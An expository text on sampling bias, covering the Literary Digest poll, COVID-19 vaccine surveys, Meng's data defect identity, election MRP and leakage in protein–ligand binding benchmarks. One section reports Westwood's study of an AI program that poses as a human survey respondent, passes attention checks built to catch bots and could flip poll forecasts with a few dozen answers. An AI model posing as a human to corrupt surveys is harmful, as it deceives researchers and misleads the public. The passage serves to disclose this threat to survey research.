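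A list that favours the rich selects on an input, wealth, so the magazine could have corrected for it by recording respondents' wealth and reweighting. If Landon's supporters were more willing to reply than equally rich supporters of Roosevelt, selection depended on the label, the respondent's vote, and reweighting by wealth would not have been enough.

The best evidence on the *Digest* poll's error is a Gallup poll of May 1937, which asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. Peverill Squire analysed the Gallup data in 1988 and found that 61 percent of people with a car or a telephone had backed Roosevelt. Squire concluded that the *Digest* poll would have picked the right winner if everyone had replied, but in what Squire called a rough calculation, attributed 11 points of the error to the mailing list and only 7 to uneven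 response.

Lusinchi adjusted the Gallup data to match the election result, the *Digest*'s own count and its response rate of 24 percent. After the adjustment, Roosevelt had the support of 54 percent of car and telephone owners, though Landon led among people who owned both. Roosevelt was favoured by 42.9 percent of the people who returned their ballots and 60.9 percent of those who didn't, and his share of the full mailing list was therefore 56.6 percent. The *Digest*'s count understated his share of the vote by 19.6 points, of which 5.9 came from the list and 13.7 from uneven response. Nearly a third of the Landon supporters on the list returned their ballots, compared with a fifth of the Roosevelt supporters.

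The exact split is uncertain. Gallup's interviewers filled quotas instead of drawing a random sample, and 64 percent of the people who remembered getting a ballot said they had returned it, far more than actually did. No official total exists for the people who didn't reply, so Lusinchi assumed that their answers needed the same correction as those of the people who did. Without that correction, the list's share of the error falls from 5.9 points to about 2. It is safer to conclude that the poll would have predicted the right winner if everyone on the list had replied, since that holds as long as more than about 52 percent of the people who didn't reply supported Roosevelt.

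Two other pieces of evidence support Lusinchi. In Chicago, Scranton and Allentown, the *Digest* had polled between a third and all of the registered voters, which should have removed most of the bias towards the rich, but the results were as wrong as they were nationally. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, a student named Don Cahalan telephoned a random sample of the people the *Digest* had picked from the local telephone book. They had split 53 to 47 for Landon, close to the city's even vote, but Landon's supporters had been twice as likely to return the ballot.

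The magazine could have done better, because its cards also asked how people had voted in 1932. Weighting the replies to match the actual 1932 result would have given Roosevelt a majority in the electoral college. Past vote is a much better variable for weighting than wealth because it is so closely related to the label. The estimated vote shares would still have been far off, presumably because people who had turned against Roosevelt since 1932 were keener to reply than those who still supported him.

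### Three surveys of vaccination

In several surveys in early 2021, American adults reported whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses, so the true rate was known to within a few percentage points. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three of the surveys with the official count in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021).

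| Survey | Source of respondents | Responses | Main weighting variables | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Random invitations to active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Random invitations to households with a known email address or mobile number | 75,000 every two weeks | Age, sex, state, education, race | 14 points |
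| Axios–Ipsos | Panel recruited by post from random addresses | 1,000 per wave | Age, gender, education, race, region, income and, in some waves, party | 4.2 points |

If the CDC's figures were off by 5 percent, the surveys' errors could be about three points larger or smaller, which would not change the order of the surveys. Axios–Ipsos's 95 percent confidence intervals included the official rate in 10 of 11 waves. Delphi–Facebook's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and were far from the official rate.

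The surveys overestimated vaccination partly because of who answered. In late March, people with no more than a high-school education made up 39 percent of adults but only 21 percent of the weighted Delphi–Facebook sample, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. The Household Pulse did weight by education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten percentage points too high in late May. Neither survey asked about political party, which was related both to vaccination and to willingness to answer surveys.

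Bradley and colleagues tested how much the weighting mattered by reweighting one wave of Axios–Ipsos with only the age and gender groups that Delphi–Facebook used. The overestimate rose from one point to two, while Delphi–Facebook was 11 points too high in the same week, so most of the difference came from recruitment. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had neither, but they made up only 1 percent of the sample, and leaving them out raised the estimate by just half a point.

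A small sample does not by itself make a poll accurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other online polls of small or medium size, and two of them also missed the official rate.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018) showed in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* that the error of any sample average is the product of three factors. In a population of N people, let Y be a person's answer, say 1 for vaccinated and 0 for unvaccinated. The selection variable s is 1 for the n people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, f = n/N is the sampled share of the population, and E is an average over the whole population.

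1. The sample average is the sum of the selected people's answers divided by the number of selected people, or E(sY) / E(s).
2. Its error is E(sY)/E(s) − E(Y), which equals [E(sY) − E(s)E(Y)] / E(s). The top of this fraction is the covariance of s and Y, and the bottom is f.
3. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of s is √(f(1−f)), because s is always 0 or 1. Dividing this by f leaves √((1−f)/f), which is the same as √((N−n)/n).

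The result is

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of Y in the population. Meng calls ρ, the correlation between being in the sample and the answer, the data defect correlation. The identity is plain algebra and holds for every sample, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are true.

In late May, the Delphi–Facebook survey estimated vaccination at 70 percent, while the CDC's figure was 53 percent, according to the Harvard Gazette's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to 'big data paradox'*. With 255 million adults and 250,000 responses, the middle factor is √1,019, or about 32. The standard deviation is √(0.53 × 0.47), or about 0.5. An error of 0.17 therefore requires a correlation of 0.17 / (32 × 0.5), or about 0.011.

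To find out what the survey was worth, we can ask how large a simple random sample would typically be this far off. The average squared error of a random sample of size k is about σ²/k. Setting this equal to the squared error of the survey gives the effective sample size:

σ² / error² = 0.25 / 0.17² ≈ 9.

This matches Bradley and colleagues' finding that the effective sample size in April was less than 10. Their measure accounts for both bias and noise, unlike the kind of effective sample size that measures only the precision lost through unequal weights.

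A correlation of 0.011 reflects a large bias here. Only one adult in a thousand was in the weekly sample, so the correlation would have been only 0.03 even if every respondent had been vaccinated. Response rates are easier to interpret. If we ignore the weights, the 70 percent of the sample who were vaccinated were 175,000 of the country's 135 million vaccinated adults, and the rest were 75,000 of its 120 million unvaccinated ones. Vaccinated people were therefore about twice as likely to be in the sample.

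In a random sample, the typical size of the correlation ρ is 1/√(N−1), or 0.00006 for American adults. It shrinks as the population grows, which cancels the growth of the middle factor, so a random sample of 1,000 works as well for a country as for a town. If people select themselves, ρ need not shrink. If it doesn't, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population, which Meng calls the law of large populations.

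The identity also gives the effective sample size, which is approximately f / ((1−f)ρ²) for a fixed ρ. Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 election. At that value, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. With a correlation of 0.05, records on half of the population would also be only as accurate as a random sample of 400.

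A census official once asked Meng and other statisticians whether they would prefer a representative 5 percent of the population or tax records that covered 80 percent but might not be representative. They chose the 5 percent, and still chose it when the official raised the 80 percent to 90. For American adults, the identity implies that the tax records covering 80 percent would be better only if the correlation were below about 0.0005.

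These formulas hold ρ fixed, but collecting more answers of the same kind raises it. If Delphi–Facebook had collected twice as many answers while vaccinated people remained twice as likely to respond, the error would have stayed at 17 points and the effective size at 9, because the rise in ρ would have offset the fall in the middle factor.

### What the Facebook survey was for

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who ran the Delphi–Facebook survey at Carnegie Mellon University, replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) to an early version of the analysis, which had put the effective size at 20. They agreed that their vaccination rates were too high, but objected that they had designed the survey to detect sudden rises in illness and to compare places, not to measure a national average. The survey needed many responses to do this for individual counties.

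A health department deciding where to send help needs to know which states have the lowest vaccination rates, and a sample of 20 people cannot rank 50 states. Reinhart and Tibshirani therefore simulated random samples of various sizes to find the size that would rank the states as accurately as their survey had. The required sample was more than 70,000 people early in the campaign, nearly 4,000 in the last week of March (one of the survey's worst weeks), and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

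The ranking looked poor in March because the states' vaccination rates were still similar, which would make them hard to rank even with a good sample. Once all adults became eligible, the states' rates diverged, and the rank correlation with the official figures (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) rose to 0.8 by early May. Bradley and colleagues report the same improvement, from 0.31 to 0.78. Meanwhile, the data defect correlation was rising, which would suggest that the data were getting worse.

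Reinhart and Tibshirani explain the rise with a model in which nobody becomes more or less likely to respond. Half of the population is keen on vaccines and is four times as likely to answer the survey as the other half, which gets vaccinated at half the rate. Four-fifths of the respondents then come from the keen half. When 40 percent of the keen half and 20 percent of the other half are vaccinated, the true rate is 30 percent, but the survey shows 36. When those figures reach 80 and 40 percent, the true rate is 60 percent and the survey shows 72. The error doubles from 6 to 12 percentage points only because vaccination rates have doubled.

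The model is a good defence against the charge that the sampling got worse, but it weakens the case for using the survey to study changes over time. The survey's documentation had recommended this use because a constant bias cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from another. In the model, the bias multiplies the true rate instead of adding to it, so it doesn't cancel, and a true rise of 30 points appears in the survey as a rise of 36. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys did overstate the speed of vaccination. They also point out that the Delphi team had itself published national estimates of vaccine uptake.

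Both sides are right about different uses of the data. The same answers were as useful as a random sample of fewer than ten people for estimating the national rate, but as useful as a random sample of thousands for ranking the states. Meng himself writes that data quality depends on the purpose of the analysis, so a single effective sample size can't describe a dataset.

Reinhart and Tibshirani's other objection is that the identity assumes true answers. If an intimidating interviewer makes everyone in a random sample say that they are vaccinated, the estimate is wrong, and anyone who calculates ρ from it will attribute the error to selection. The surveys' questions differed. Axios–Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had been vaccinated and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers, which may have made it easier for unvaccinated people to be honest. Bradley and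 colleagues accept that ρ doesn't measure selection alone when some answers are false. The effective sample size remains valid because it depends only on the total error, but false answers may account for some of the 17 points.

### The same formula for a classifier's test score

A classifier's error rate is also a population average. Meng's identity allows Y to be any number calculated from a person's data, so it can be the loss ℓ, which is 1 if the classifier mislabels the case and 0 if not. Meng does not make this substitution, but it follows directly:

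measured error − true error = ρ(s, ℓ) × √((N − n)/n) × σ(ℓ).

Here ρ(s, ℓ) is the correlation between being in the test set and being misclassified.

A hypothetical speech-recognition app has 10 million users and fails for 20 percent of them. The developer asks for volunteers to test it and gets 100,000. People for whom the app works are twice as likely to volunteer, because many of the others have stopped using it. The measured error is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 2 × 0.8), or 11 percent. The correlation between volunteering and the app failing is only −0.022, but the effective size of the test set is 0.16 / 0.089², or about 20. For a random sample of 100,000 users, the chance of underestimating the error by five percentage points or more would be at most e^(−500).

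The relevant correlation, ρ, is between inclusion in the test set and the classifier's loss, not the label or the inputs. A test set can have far too many young people and still give the right score if the classifier is equally accurate at all ages. ρ also depends on both the classifier and the test set. A second classifier that fails on different people would have a different ρ on the same volunteers, so a test set that gives an accurate score for an old model may not give one for its replacement.

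Comparing two classifiers can be easier than estimating the accuracy of one, just as ranking the states was easier than estimating the national rate. Y is now the difference between the two classifiers' losses, which is zero when both are right or both are wrong. If a test set drawn from volunteers underrepresents only cases that both classifiers get wrong, the better classifier will still score higher, but the gap will be exaggerated. If it underrepresents cases that only the second classifier gets right, the first may score higher even though it is worse.

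The developer can't calculate ρ from the volunteers, because s is 1 for all of them. To estimate ρ, the developer needs the true error rate from another source, such as a small random sample of users whom the developer persuades to take the test. A few hundred such users would give a better estimate of the app's error rate than the 100,000 volunteers.

### The Xbox poll and post-stratification

Some very unrepresentative samples have given good estimates after adjustment. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman, 2015) used a poll on the Xbox games console. About 346,000 people answered it in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, many of them more than once. The sample was 93 percent male and 65 percent under 30, while the electorate was 47 percent male and 19 percent under 30. The raw answers pointed to a clear win for the Republican,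 Mitt Romney. The adjusted estimates agreed with those of leading analysts, who had averaged hundreds of conventional polls and correctly expected Barack Obama to win.

The adjustment is called multilevel regression and post-stratification. Post-stratification weights each group, or cell, by its share of the population. The same calculation recovered the hypothetical town's rate of high blood pressure using only two cells, young and old. The Xbox poll needed many more cells, and handling them took three steps.

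1. **Define the cells.** Wang and colleagues used sex, race, age group, education, state, party, ideology and vote in the 2008 election. All the combinations together make 176,256 cells, or about two respondents per cell on average, and many cells had none.
2. **Estimate support for Obama in every cell.** A multilevel regression predicts each cell's support from its characteristics, so that a cell with few respondents borrows information from similar ones. In a simplified version, the estimate is a mixture of the average in the cell itself and the prediction from other cells. The cell's own average gets the weight n/(n + σ²/τ²), where n is its number of respondents, σ² is the variance between people within a cell, and τ² is the variance of the cells around their predictions. If σ² is 0.25 and τ is 0.1, the ratio σ²/τ² is 25. A cell with 100 respondents relies on its own data for 80 percent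 of the estimate, a cell with five for 17 percent, and an empty cell not at all.
3. **Average over the electorate.** The national estimate is Σ N꜀θ꜀ / Σ N꜀, where θ꜀ is the estimated support in cell c and N꜀ is the number of voters in it. Wang and colleagues took the sizes of the cells from the exit poll of the 2008 election.

The result is accurate only if Xbox players vote like everyone else in the same cell. An 80-year-old woman who answers polls on a games console may be unusual, but this biases the result only if she also votes differently from other women of her age, education, party and voting history. The cell sizes must also be right, which requires the 2012 electorate to resemble that of 2008. Where cells are empty or nearly empty, the regression must be correct, because there are few or no data to check it against.

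Party and past vote probably explain much of the success. Most Americans vote for the same party every time, so people with the same party and the same 2008 vote mostly voted alike, which left little room for selection to distort the results. The *Digest* had asked about past votes but didn't use them, and the two large vaccine surveys didn't record party. Using the method elsewhere requires an input that predicts the label as well as past vote does and whose distribution in the population is known. One success in a fairly stable election doesn't show that such an input exists for other topics.

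For weighted averages, Meng's identity uses the correlation between the answer and the weighted selection variable, and replaces n with the smaller sample size that remains after allowing for unequal weights. In the Household Pulse, the weights reduced 75,000 answers to the equivalent of about 16,000, which more than doubled the middle factor. Weighting therefore reduced the error only if it cut the correlation by more than half.

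A pollster who knows the true average of one answer can also weight the sample to match it. Since June 2021, another American panel, AP–NORC, has weighted its COVID-19 surveys so that the vaccination rate matches the CDC's. This eliminates the error in the vaccination rate, but other answers improve only to the extent that they are related to vaccination.

### Online panels and answers written by AI

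Post-stratification corrects for an unrepresentative mix of respondents, but it assumes that they are all real people. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood built an AI program that fills in online surveys as a consistent character with a given age, education and background. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions that survey firms use to catch careless respondents and bots. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 false answers would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 election.

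The numbers are small partly because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a one-point lead is 15 people. Westwood's experiment shows that such a program can get past the checks, but it did not measure how many answers in existing panels come from such programs.

False respondents are a different problem from selection because they don't belong to the population, so no selection probability applies to them. Weighting can make them more harmful. A program that claims to be a young man without a degree in a rural area will be weighted as part of a group with few real respondents, and its answer may count as much as those of several real people. Panels that recruit by post from a list of addresses have some protection because one person can't easily join many times, but a real panel member can still let a program write the answers.

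### Learning from samples with known probabilities

National statistical offices avoid many of these problems by choosing the sample themselves. They know each population member's chance π of selection, so they can estimate a population total without bias by weighting each answer by 1/π. Statisticians have used this method since the 1950s. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) extends it to predictions from any learning algorithm, without assuming that the algorithm's model is correct.

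In their method, the statistician draws a random sample from the population, labels it, and randomly splits it into a training set and a test set. The theory requires that the average prediction for any given case, over repeated draws, be the same whether the case is in the test set or outside the sample. A simple random sample followed by a simple random split satisfies this condition for every algorithm. The average mistake on the test cases is then an unbiased estimate of the average mistake on the unlabelled ones, and the statistician can subtract it from the predictions. If the selection probabilities differ, a sampled case with selection probability π counts 1/π − 1 times, which is the number of unsampled cases it represents. For example, an image with a selection probability of 1/50 represents 49 unsampled images.

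Zhang, Tam and colleagues tested this on 10,000 satellite images, some of which showed coffee fields. They repeatedly drew 200 images at random and used a nearest-neighbour classifier to estimate what share of the 10,000 showed coffee fields. With inputs poorly suited to the classifier, the estimate was on average 1.8 percentage points too low before the correction and 0.1 too low after it. The estimated accuracy was about 0.1 points too high both before the correction (94.5 percent against a true 94.4) and after it (92.3 against 92.2).

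The correction improved the estimate of the total but made the labels of individual images less accurate. Subtracting the average mistake pushes some predicted probabilities below 0 or above 1, and cutting them off at those limits loses accuracy. With better inputs, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, from 98.9 to 98.7 percent.

The accuracy guarantee applies to classifiers that draw each label at random according to the predicted probabilities, so an image with a predicted probability of 0.2 for coffee has a 20 percent chance of being labelled "coffee". It doesn't apply to the usual rule of predicting the more likely label, which generally gives biased totals. If 20 percent of a group of similar images show coffee fields, that rule would label no image in the group "coffee".

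When a statistician samples satellite images, every image selected enters the sample, so the statistician knows exactly how likely each one was to be included. In a poll, the polling firm knows only how likely each person was to be invited, because people can decline. About half of those invited to the Axios–Ipsos poll answered it, and the firm can only estimate how likely each of them was to answer.

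## Protein structure databases built from the targets researchers chose

The Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of three-dimensional protein structures, contains proteins that researchers wanted to study and were able to. Nobody knows how likely any given protein was to be included. When programs are trained on the PDB to predict how drug molecules bind to proteins, their test scores depend heavily on how closely the test cases resemble the training data.

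### What the databases hold

A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs are ligands, small molecules that fit into a cavity in the protein, called a pocket, and change what the protein does. Each entry in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) gives the positions of the atoms in a protein or in a complex, which is a protein with a ligand in place. The archive started in 1971 with seven structures and now has more than 260,000, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*.

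PDBbind takes complexes from the PDB and adds a measurement of how strongly the ligand binds. Its 2020 version has 19,443 complexes with ligands, and *PLANET v2.0* (2026) gives 22,920 for the 2021 version. The measurement is a concentration, K, and a lower K means stronger binding. In one common type of measurement, K is the concentration of ligand at which half of the protein molecules have a ligand attached. Models predict the negative logarithm,

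pK = −log₁₀ K,

so one more unit means binding that is ten times as strong. The label is a number here instead of a class, but selection can distort it in the same ways.

Developers usually test such models on CASF-2016, a set of 285 complexes covering 57 proteins with five ligands each. They train the models on the rest of PDBbind.

### How a complex gets into PDBbind

A protein enters a database only after someone chooses to study it. Research has concentrated on a few diseases, such as cancer, and the effect is visible in DrugBank, a database of drugs and the proteins they act on. *Drug Target Identification with Machine Learning* found that 5 percent of the 2,670 human proteins in DrugBank account for 44 percent of the known interactions.

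The protein then usually has to form a crystal. By 2015, 89 percent of PDB entries had come from X-ray crystallography, which works out the positions of atoms from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. But *Analysis of crystallization data in the Protein Data Bank* (Kirkwood, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2015) reports that only about 18 percent of purified proteins form good enough crystals. Small, compact proteins that dissolve in water have the best chance of crystallizing. *Ten rules for a structural bioinformatic analysis* (Wankowicz, 2025) reports that membrane proteins and proteins without a fixed shape account for 20 to 30 percent of genes but less than 2 percent of PDB entries.

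When a membrane protein is in the archive, the part inside the membrane may still be missing, because researchers often crystallise only the parts that stick out. *Functional Coverage of the Human Genome by Existing Structures* measured this in 2005 for transporters, proteins that carry substances across membranes. Known structures covered 21 percent of their domains (parts that fold on their own) but only 12 percent of the whole structures.

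The selection described so far depends on the protein, which is an input. Selection of ligands also depends on the label, because a molecule that hardly binds will seldom show up in a crystal, and chemists have little reason to try crystallizing it. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Redefining the Task of Bioactivity Prediction* that collections of experimental structures often lack inactive molecules. But when a drug company searches a library of millions of molecules, nearly all of them are inactive. When selection depends on both the input and the label, the true rates can't be determined from the sample alone.

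Successful projects also generate many entries. Once chemists have the structure of a protein with one promising ligand, they make dozens of variants of the ligand and determine the protein's structure with those too. In a fragment screen, they soak crystals of one protein in hundreds of small molecules and keep every structure in which a molecule has bound. Wankowicz warns that these screens are making the imbalance worse.

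### Near-duplicates and random splits

Series of similar complexes break independence. In the school example, students who worked in groups of five and passed or failed together made the test result noisier. A random split adds a worse problem called leakage, in which information about the test examples reaches the model in training. Suppose the teacher puts a random fifth of the students in the test set. Each test student has four partners, and the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8 percent. A rule that copies the result of the most similar training student will get almost every test student right, even if it is useless for next year's class.

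Leakage is easy to miss when each example is a pair, as in PDBbind. Two complexes with different ligands look like separate examples even if they contain the same protein. In *Navigating the pitfalls of applying machine learning in genomics*, Whalen, Schreiber and Noble (2022) simulated networks of pairs in which the inputs were unrelated to whether two members interacted. Two standard classifiers still appeared to work under ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data at random and averages the test scores. They had learned which members had many partners in the training set and predicted more partners for those members in the test set. In densely connected networks, this can raise a score on a 0-to-1 scale by more than 0.5. When Whalen and colleagues kept related pairs on the same side of the split, the classifiers did no better than guessing.

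Whether a random split is a mistake depends on how the model will be used. It fairly estimates how well the model will do on further members of the same series, which is what a chemist halfway through a series needs to know. The estimate is far too optimistic for someone starting work on a new protein.

Splitting by group requires deciding which examples are similar enough to belong together. A simpler check is to keep the random split but report accuracy separately for test examples with and without close relatives in the training set. *Refnd* (2026) did this for models that predict how well peptides (short chains of amino acids) kill microbes. Accuracy was much higher for peptides with close relatives, and the overall score mainly reflected accuracy on those peptides.

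### The CleanSplit filter

In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) measured the leakage from PDBbind into the CASF tests and found nearly 600 close matches between training and test complexes, involving 49 percent of the test complexes. Almost half of the training complexes also belonged to clusters of similar ones, so holding some out at random for validation would cause leakage too.

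They compared pairs of complexes in four ways. The TM-score measures how similar the folded shapes of the two proteins are, and the Tanimoto score, T, measures how similar the chemical structures of the two ligands are. Both scores run from 0 to 1. To compare the ligands' positions, they laid one protein over the other and calculated the typical distance, d, between the atoms of the two ligands, in ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre). They also compared the two pK values.

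The filter then checks each training complex against each test complex:

1. If the pK values differ by more than 1, the training complex stays.
2. If T is above 0.9, the training complex goes, whatever its protein.
3. If the TM-score is 0.8 or lower, it stays.
4. If T + (1 − d) is above 0.8, it goes. Ligands with T = 0.6 therefore count as too similar if d is less than 0.8 Å, and a higher T allows a larger distance.

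These rules removed 711 training complexes, or 4 percent. A second pass thinned the clusters within the training set. It linked two complexes if their TM-score was above 0.8, T + (1 − d) was above 1.3 and their pK values were within 0.5 of each other. It then repeatedly deleted the complex with the most links until no links remained, which removed another 1,451 complexes. Graber and colleagues named the remaining training set CleanSplit.

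The second pass works like crude importance weighting, because keeping one of five near-identical complexes has much the same effect as giving each a weight of one-fifth. Neither method can add the membrane proteins that nobody has crystallised.

Under the first rule, Graber and colleagues kept similar complexes with different pK values because they show how a small change in a molecule can greatly alter its binding. As a result, the filter removes a near-duplicate when copying its label would give roughly the right answer, but may keep it when copying would give the wrong one. A model that relies on copying may therefore do worse on CleanSplit than it would if all near-duplicates were removed.

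The filter also treats complexes as different if they have the same protein but sufficiently different ligands. Graber and colleagues describe the filtered training set as strictly separate from the test sets. This is true by their definition of similarity, but many of the test proteins may still appear in the training set with different ligands.

### How much of the score was leakage

Graber and colleagues tested how well a program could predict pK values by copying from the training set, without any learning. The program finds the five training complexes most similar to a test complex and averages their pK values. On CASF-2016, its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, which is competitive with some published neural networks. A version that compared only the ligands reached 0.707. With CleanSplit as the training set, the correlations fell to 0.653 and 0.625.

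A correlation of 0.653 is still substantial. Some of it may come from remaining leakage and some from real chemistry, since loosely similar molecules often bind with similar strength. This program is therefore a more informative baseline for neural networks than a correlation of zero.

Graber and colleagues also wanted to retrain the best published models, but the code, instructions or data for most were unavailable. They managed to retrain two, Pafnucy and GenScore. Pafnucy, from 2018, divides the space around the ligand into small cubes and processes them much as an image classifier processes pixels. GenScore, which is newer, represents the complex as a network of connected points. The group also built its own model, GEMS, which links the ligand's atoms to nearby amino acids in the protein and uses additional inputs from language models trained on protein sequences and chemical formulas.

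The table gives the root-mean-square error on CASF-2016 in units of pK, for the methods with figures for both training sets.

| Method | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Average of five with most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

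Pafnucy had the lowest error of any model tested on the whole of CASF-2016 until near-duplicates of the test complexes were filtered out of its training data. Its typical error in predicting the binding constant K then grew from about elevenfold to about thirtyfold. GenScore's error grew much less, reaching 1.362 log units (about 23-fold) when it was trained on CleanSplit, the filtered dataset.

GEMS did best on CleanSplit, but its lead over GenScore was small. Graber and colleagues had reworked the design of GEMS after a first version did poorly on the filtered data, but ran GenScore with its default settings. GenScore also had an advantage, because the standard test script rescales its outputs to fit the measured values in the test set.

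More convincing evidence for filtering comes from the 144 CASF-2016 complexes that had no close match in PDBbind even before filtering. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.483 when trained on all of PDBbind and 1.367 when trained on the smaller CleanSplit. Removing the clusters within the training set also lowered the validation score but improved the test score. Graber and colleagues infer that models fit the big clusters at the expense of everything else, which is how a global learner behaves under covariate shift.

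In an earlier study, *Leak Proof PDBBind*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) divided PDBbind so that similar proteins and ligands did not appear in both the training and test sets. They retrained four scoring methods on this split and found that the methods then did better on new complexes, including a set assembled from structures deposited since 2020.

In *HonestAffinity*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this division to test individual design choices. The division has three test sets with increasingly strict limits on similarity to the training data. They trained the same small network with and without inputs from a large protein language model. The extra inputs raised the correlation by 0.034 on CASF-2016 but lowered it by 0.024, 0.042 and 0.064 on the three strict test sets. A developer who tested only on CASF-2016 would have kept a feature that makes predictions worse on unfamiliar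 complexes.

Graber and colleagues found the opposite, that language-model inputs improved GEMS on the test set only after filtering. The results probably differ because CleanSplit can keep a test protein in training as long as its ligands are different, while the strict sets exclude more of the related proteins. Wei and colleagues suggest that the language model is good at distinguishing members of a protein family, which helps only if that family was in the training data.

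### Models that see only the protein or only the ligand

Binding depends on how the protein and the ligand fit together, so a model that sees only one of them should do badly. Researchers can test this by deleting the other one and training the model again. If the score barely changes, the full model may also be relying on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the labels in the dataset without reflecting the relation of interest. (Classifiers of medical images can take a similar shortcut by recognising the hospital.)

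Huang and colleagues trained a model on the pocket alone, using a benchmark of 4,463 complexes derived from PDBbind. The model matched or beat models that were also given the ligand. The result was the same whether the benchmark limited sequence similarity between training and test proteins to 60 percent or to 30 percent.

They attribute it to the small number of ligands per protein. PDBbind typically has only one ligand for each pocket, so a model can learn the typical binding strength for each kind of protein without learning what distinguishes one ligand from another. The usual scoring method hides this problem. Suppose one protein has three ligands with pK values of 8, 9 and 10, and another has three with values of 3, 4 and 5. A model that predicts 9 for every ligand of the first protein and 4 for every ligand of the second has a correlation of 0.95 over the six complexes, but it can't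 help a chemist choose among three molecules for the same protein.

Huang and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation separately for each pocket and averaged the results. For a model trained on PDBbind, the correlation fell from 0.430 to 0.245 on one type of measurement and from 0.368 to 0.040 on another. They also assembled a much larger dataset, averaging more than a hundred ligands per pocket, and used docking programs to estimate each ligand's position. Training on it raised the first within-pocket correlation to 0.345, but the second was still only 0.036. So having many ligands per protein was not always enough, though the test covered only ten proteins and the estimated positions add errors.

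The last row of the previous table shows the reverse experiment, in which GEMS was given only the ligand. When trained on PDBbind, this version had a lower error than AutoDock Vina, a widely used docking program, and several published neural networks. On CleanSplit its error rose to 1.572, from which Graber and colleagues conclude that the full GEMS model, with an error of 1.308, understands how proteins and ligands interact. The gap shows that the full model uses the protein, but it could be using it to look up a typical binding strength, as Huang and colleagues describe. Deleting the protein cannot distinguish this from an understanding of the interaction. A better test is to rank several ligands of the same protein. Graber and colleagues did this for the 57 proteins in CASF-2016, and GEMS did better than Pafnucy and GenScore.

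### Structures released after training

Another group of models predicts the pose, meaning where the ligand sits and how it is oriented. Co-folding models predict the positions of all the atoms in the complex from the protein's amino-acid sequence and the ligand's chemical formula. The best known is AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) compared it with three models of similar design, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 complexes released after 30 September 2021, the cutoff date for the models' training data.

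Testing on newer structures ensures that a model hasn't seen the exact answer, but researchers keep returning to the same proteins. Three-quarters of the ligands in the benchmark had a similarity of more than 50, on a scale of 0 to 100, to something in the training data. In PoseBusters, an older test set that developers often use, 87 percent of complexes were above 50.

The similarity measure multiplies two numbers. The first is how much the test ligand and a training ligand overlap in volume and chemical features when their bound shapes are superimposed. The second is the share of amino acids around the test ligand that have a counterpart around the training ligand. An overlap of 80 percent and a share of 50 percent give a similarity of 40. A high score therefore requires a similar ligand pose in a similar pocket. The measure detects leakage that common rules miss. Developers often treat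 a protein as new if its sequence is less than 40 percent identical to every sequence in the training set, but such a protein can still have the same fold, pocket and way of binding as a training protein.

Each model produced 25 candidate structures per complex, and Škrinjar and colleagues scored the one that the model ranked highest. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand's atoms were typically less than 2 Å from their true positions and the distances between ligand and protein were accurate. When they grouped the test complexes by similarity to the training data, the success rate of all four models rose with similarity. AlphaFold 3 did slightly better than the others.

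Unfamiliar complexes might simply be harder. To check this, Škrinjar and colleagues took the true structure of each protein with its ligand removed, and used a conventional docking program to put the ligand back. Docking programs try out many poses and score them with approximate physical formulas, so they don't depend on similar examples in the same way. The program did about equally well in all the bins, which means that the unfamiliar complexes are no harder physically. (It had an unrealistic advantage, since in practice nobody knows the exact shape of the pocket with the ligand in place, but this applied to all the bins.)

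The trend was the same with one representative per cluster, which suggests that a few over-studied proteins did not produce it. The largest cluster in the benchmark contained 171 structures of the SARS-CoV-2 main protease, an enzyme the virus needs to reproduce, and the second largest contained 136 protein kinases.

Even in the low-similarity bins, the models had some success with molecules that occur with many different proteins in the PDB, such as those related to amino acids, nucleotides and enzyme cofactors. Without these common ligands, success followed similarity even more closely. Drug-like molecules usually appear with only a few proteins, so the models have little chance to learn how the same molecule behaves in different pockets.

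The models mostly failed by misplacing an unfamiliar ligand in a pocket that was often familiar. They got the shape of the pocket roughly right in at least 90 percent of their predictions. A simple program that found the most similar training complex and copied the pose of its ligand came close to AlphaFold 3 in the high-similarity bins. The program had an advantage, because Škrinjar and colleagues used the true answer to choose which complex to copy. Copying could explain much of the models' success on familiar complexes, but this result doesn't prove that they copy.

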